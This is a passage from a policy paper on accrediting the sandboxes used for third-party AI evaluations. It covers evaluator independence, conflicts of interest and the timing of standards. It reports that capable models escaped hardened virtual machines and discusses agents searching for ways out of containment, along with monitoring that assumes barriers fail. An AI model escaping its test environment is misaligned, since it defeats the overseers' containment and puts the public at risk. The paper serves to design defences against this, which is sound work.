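False assurance is harder to prevent. A customer may assume that an evaluation is reliable or a model is safe because the testing environment is accredited, but accreditation would establish neither. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that building evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure is still notoriously difficult. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a related concern about outside evaluators whose access does not produce useful results.

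Accrediting test environments avoids part of this problem because the claim is much narrower and an engineer can test it directly. The certificate should state that claim, the date, the configuration tested and the routes the assessor tried, because people would be likely to read too much into a simple pass mark.

Accreditation would do less to reduce the developer's leverage over evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company under evaluation and worries that an unfavourable report would mean no job and no further invitations. The paper argues that AEF-1 cannot address developers' use of future access as leverage, and that its employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The forum's letter calls for protection from retaliation, but a developer can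 decline to invite an evaluator again.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* links to a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of pre-release testing. AISI had recently published embarrassing findings about Mythos 5, but its test had also put members of the public at risk, so it is hard to infer Anthropic's motive from the refusal alone. Accreditation would make such cases easier to judge, because a developer could not plausibly blame poor isolation for refusing an evaluator whose environment had just passed a witnessed test. However, accreditation would not oblige the developer to grant access, which only a law or a binding agreement could do.

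An assessor who only checks isolation is not subject to the same leverage, because that assessor does not need to see the model's results, works for the accreditation body, and would receive the next assignment at random. Conflict-of-interest rules should still cover past employment, job offers, investments and other business. According to another ITPro headline, Anthropic has made the consultancy Accenture an embedded evaluator. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, which the forum's conditions would seem to rule out.

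Formal standards may arrive too late. California's registry is due more than two years from now, and NIST's framework was still open for comment in August. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. Models change within months, so a detailed list of approved products and settings would soon be obsolete.

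A standard that specifies results would go out of date more slowly. A requirement that no traffic from any machine in the test reach the assessor's server applies to any sandbox, and the technical panel could update the list of routes and planted faults every few months. Developers need not wait for legislation. Anthropic drew up rules for its partners within about a month of disclosing its incidents, and the large developers could together require witnessed tests from any evaluator that wants a model with reduced safeguards. A contractual scheme should have an end date, because it would leave developers with too much control in the long run.

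Accreditation requirements cannot fully answer the objection that a capable agent may escape a correctly configured environment. OpenAI's strongest models got out of virtual machines that its engineers had just hardened. Probing an environment can reveal misconfigurations but gives little information about how strong the correctly configured barriers are, and a certificate based on last year's model may be worthless for this year's. Standardisation could increase the risk if every accredited evaluator used the same design, because an agent that found one flaw could exploit it everywhere.

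For this reason, tier 3 includes an attack by the model itself, repeated whenever the model changes, and monitoring that assumes the barrier may fail. Raftari measures success by whether harmful effects stay limited even when an agent keeps searching for a way out, which is a stricter standard than whether the agent behaved well. The accreditation body also needs the power to declare that no available environment is good enough for testing a particular model with its safeguards removed. The developer would then have to keep some safeguards on, test weaker versions or postpone the test, and would know less about what its model could do.
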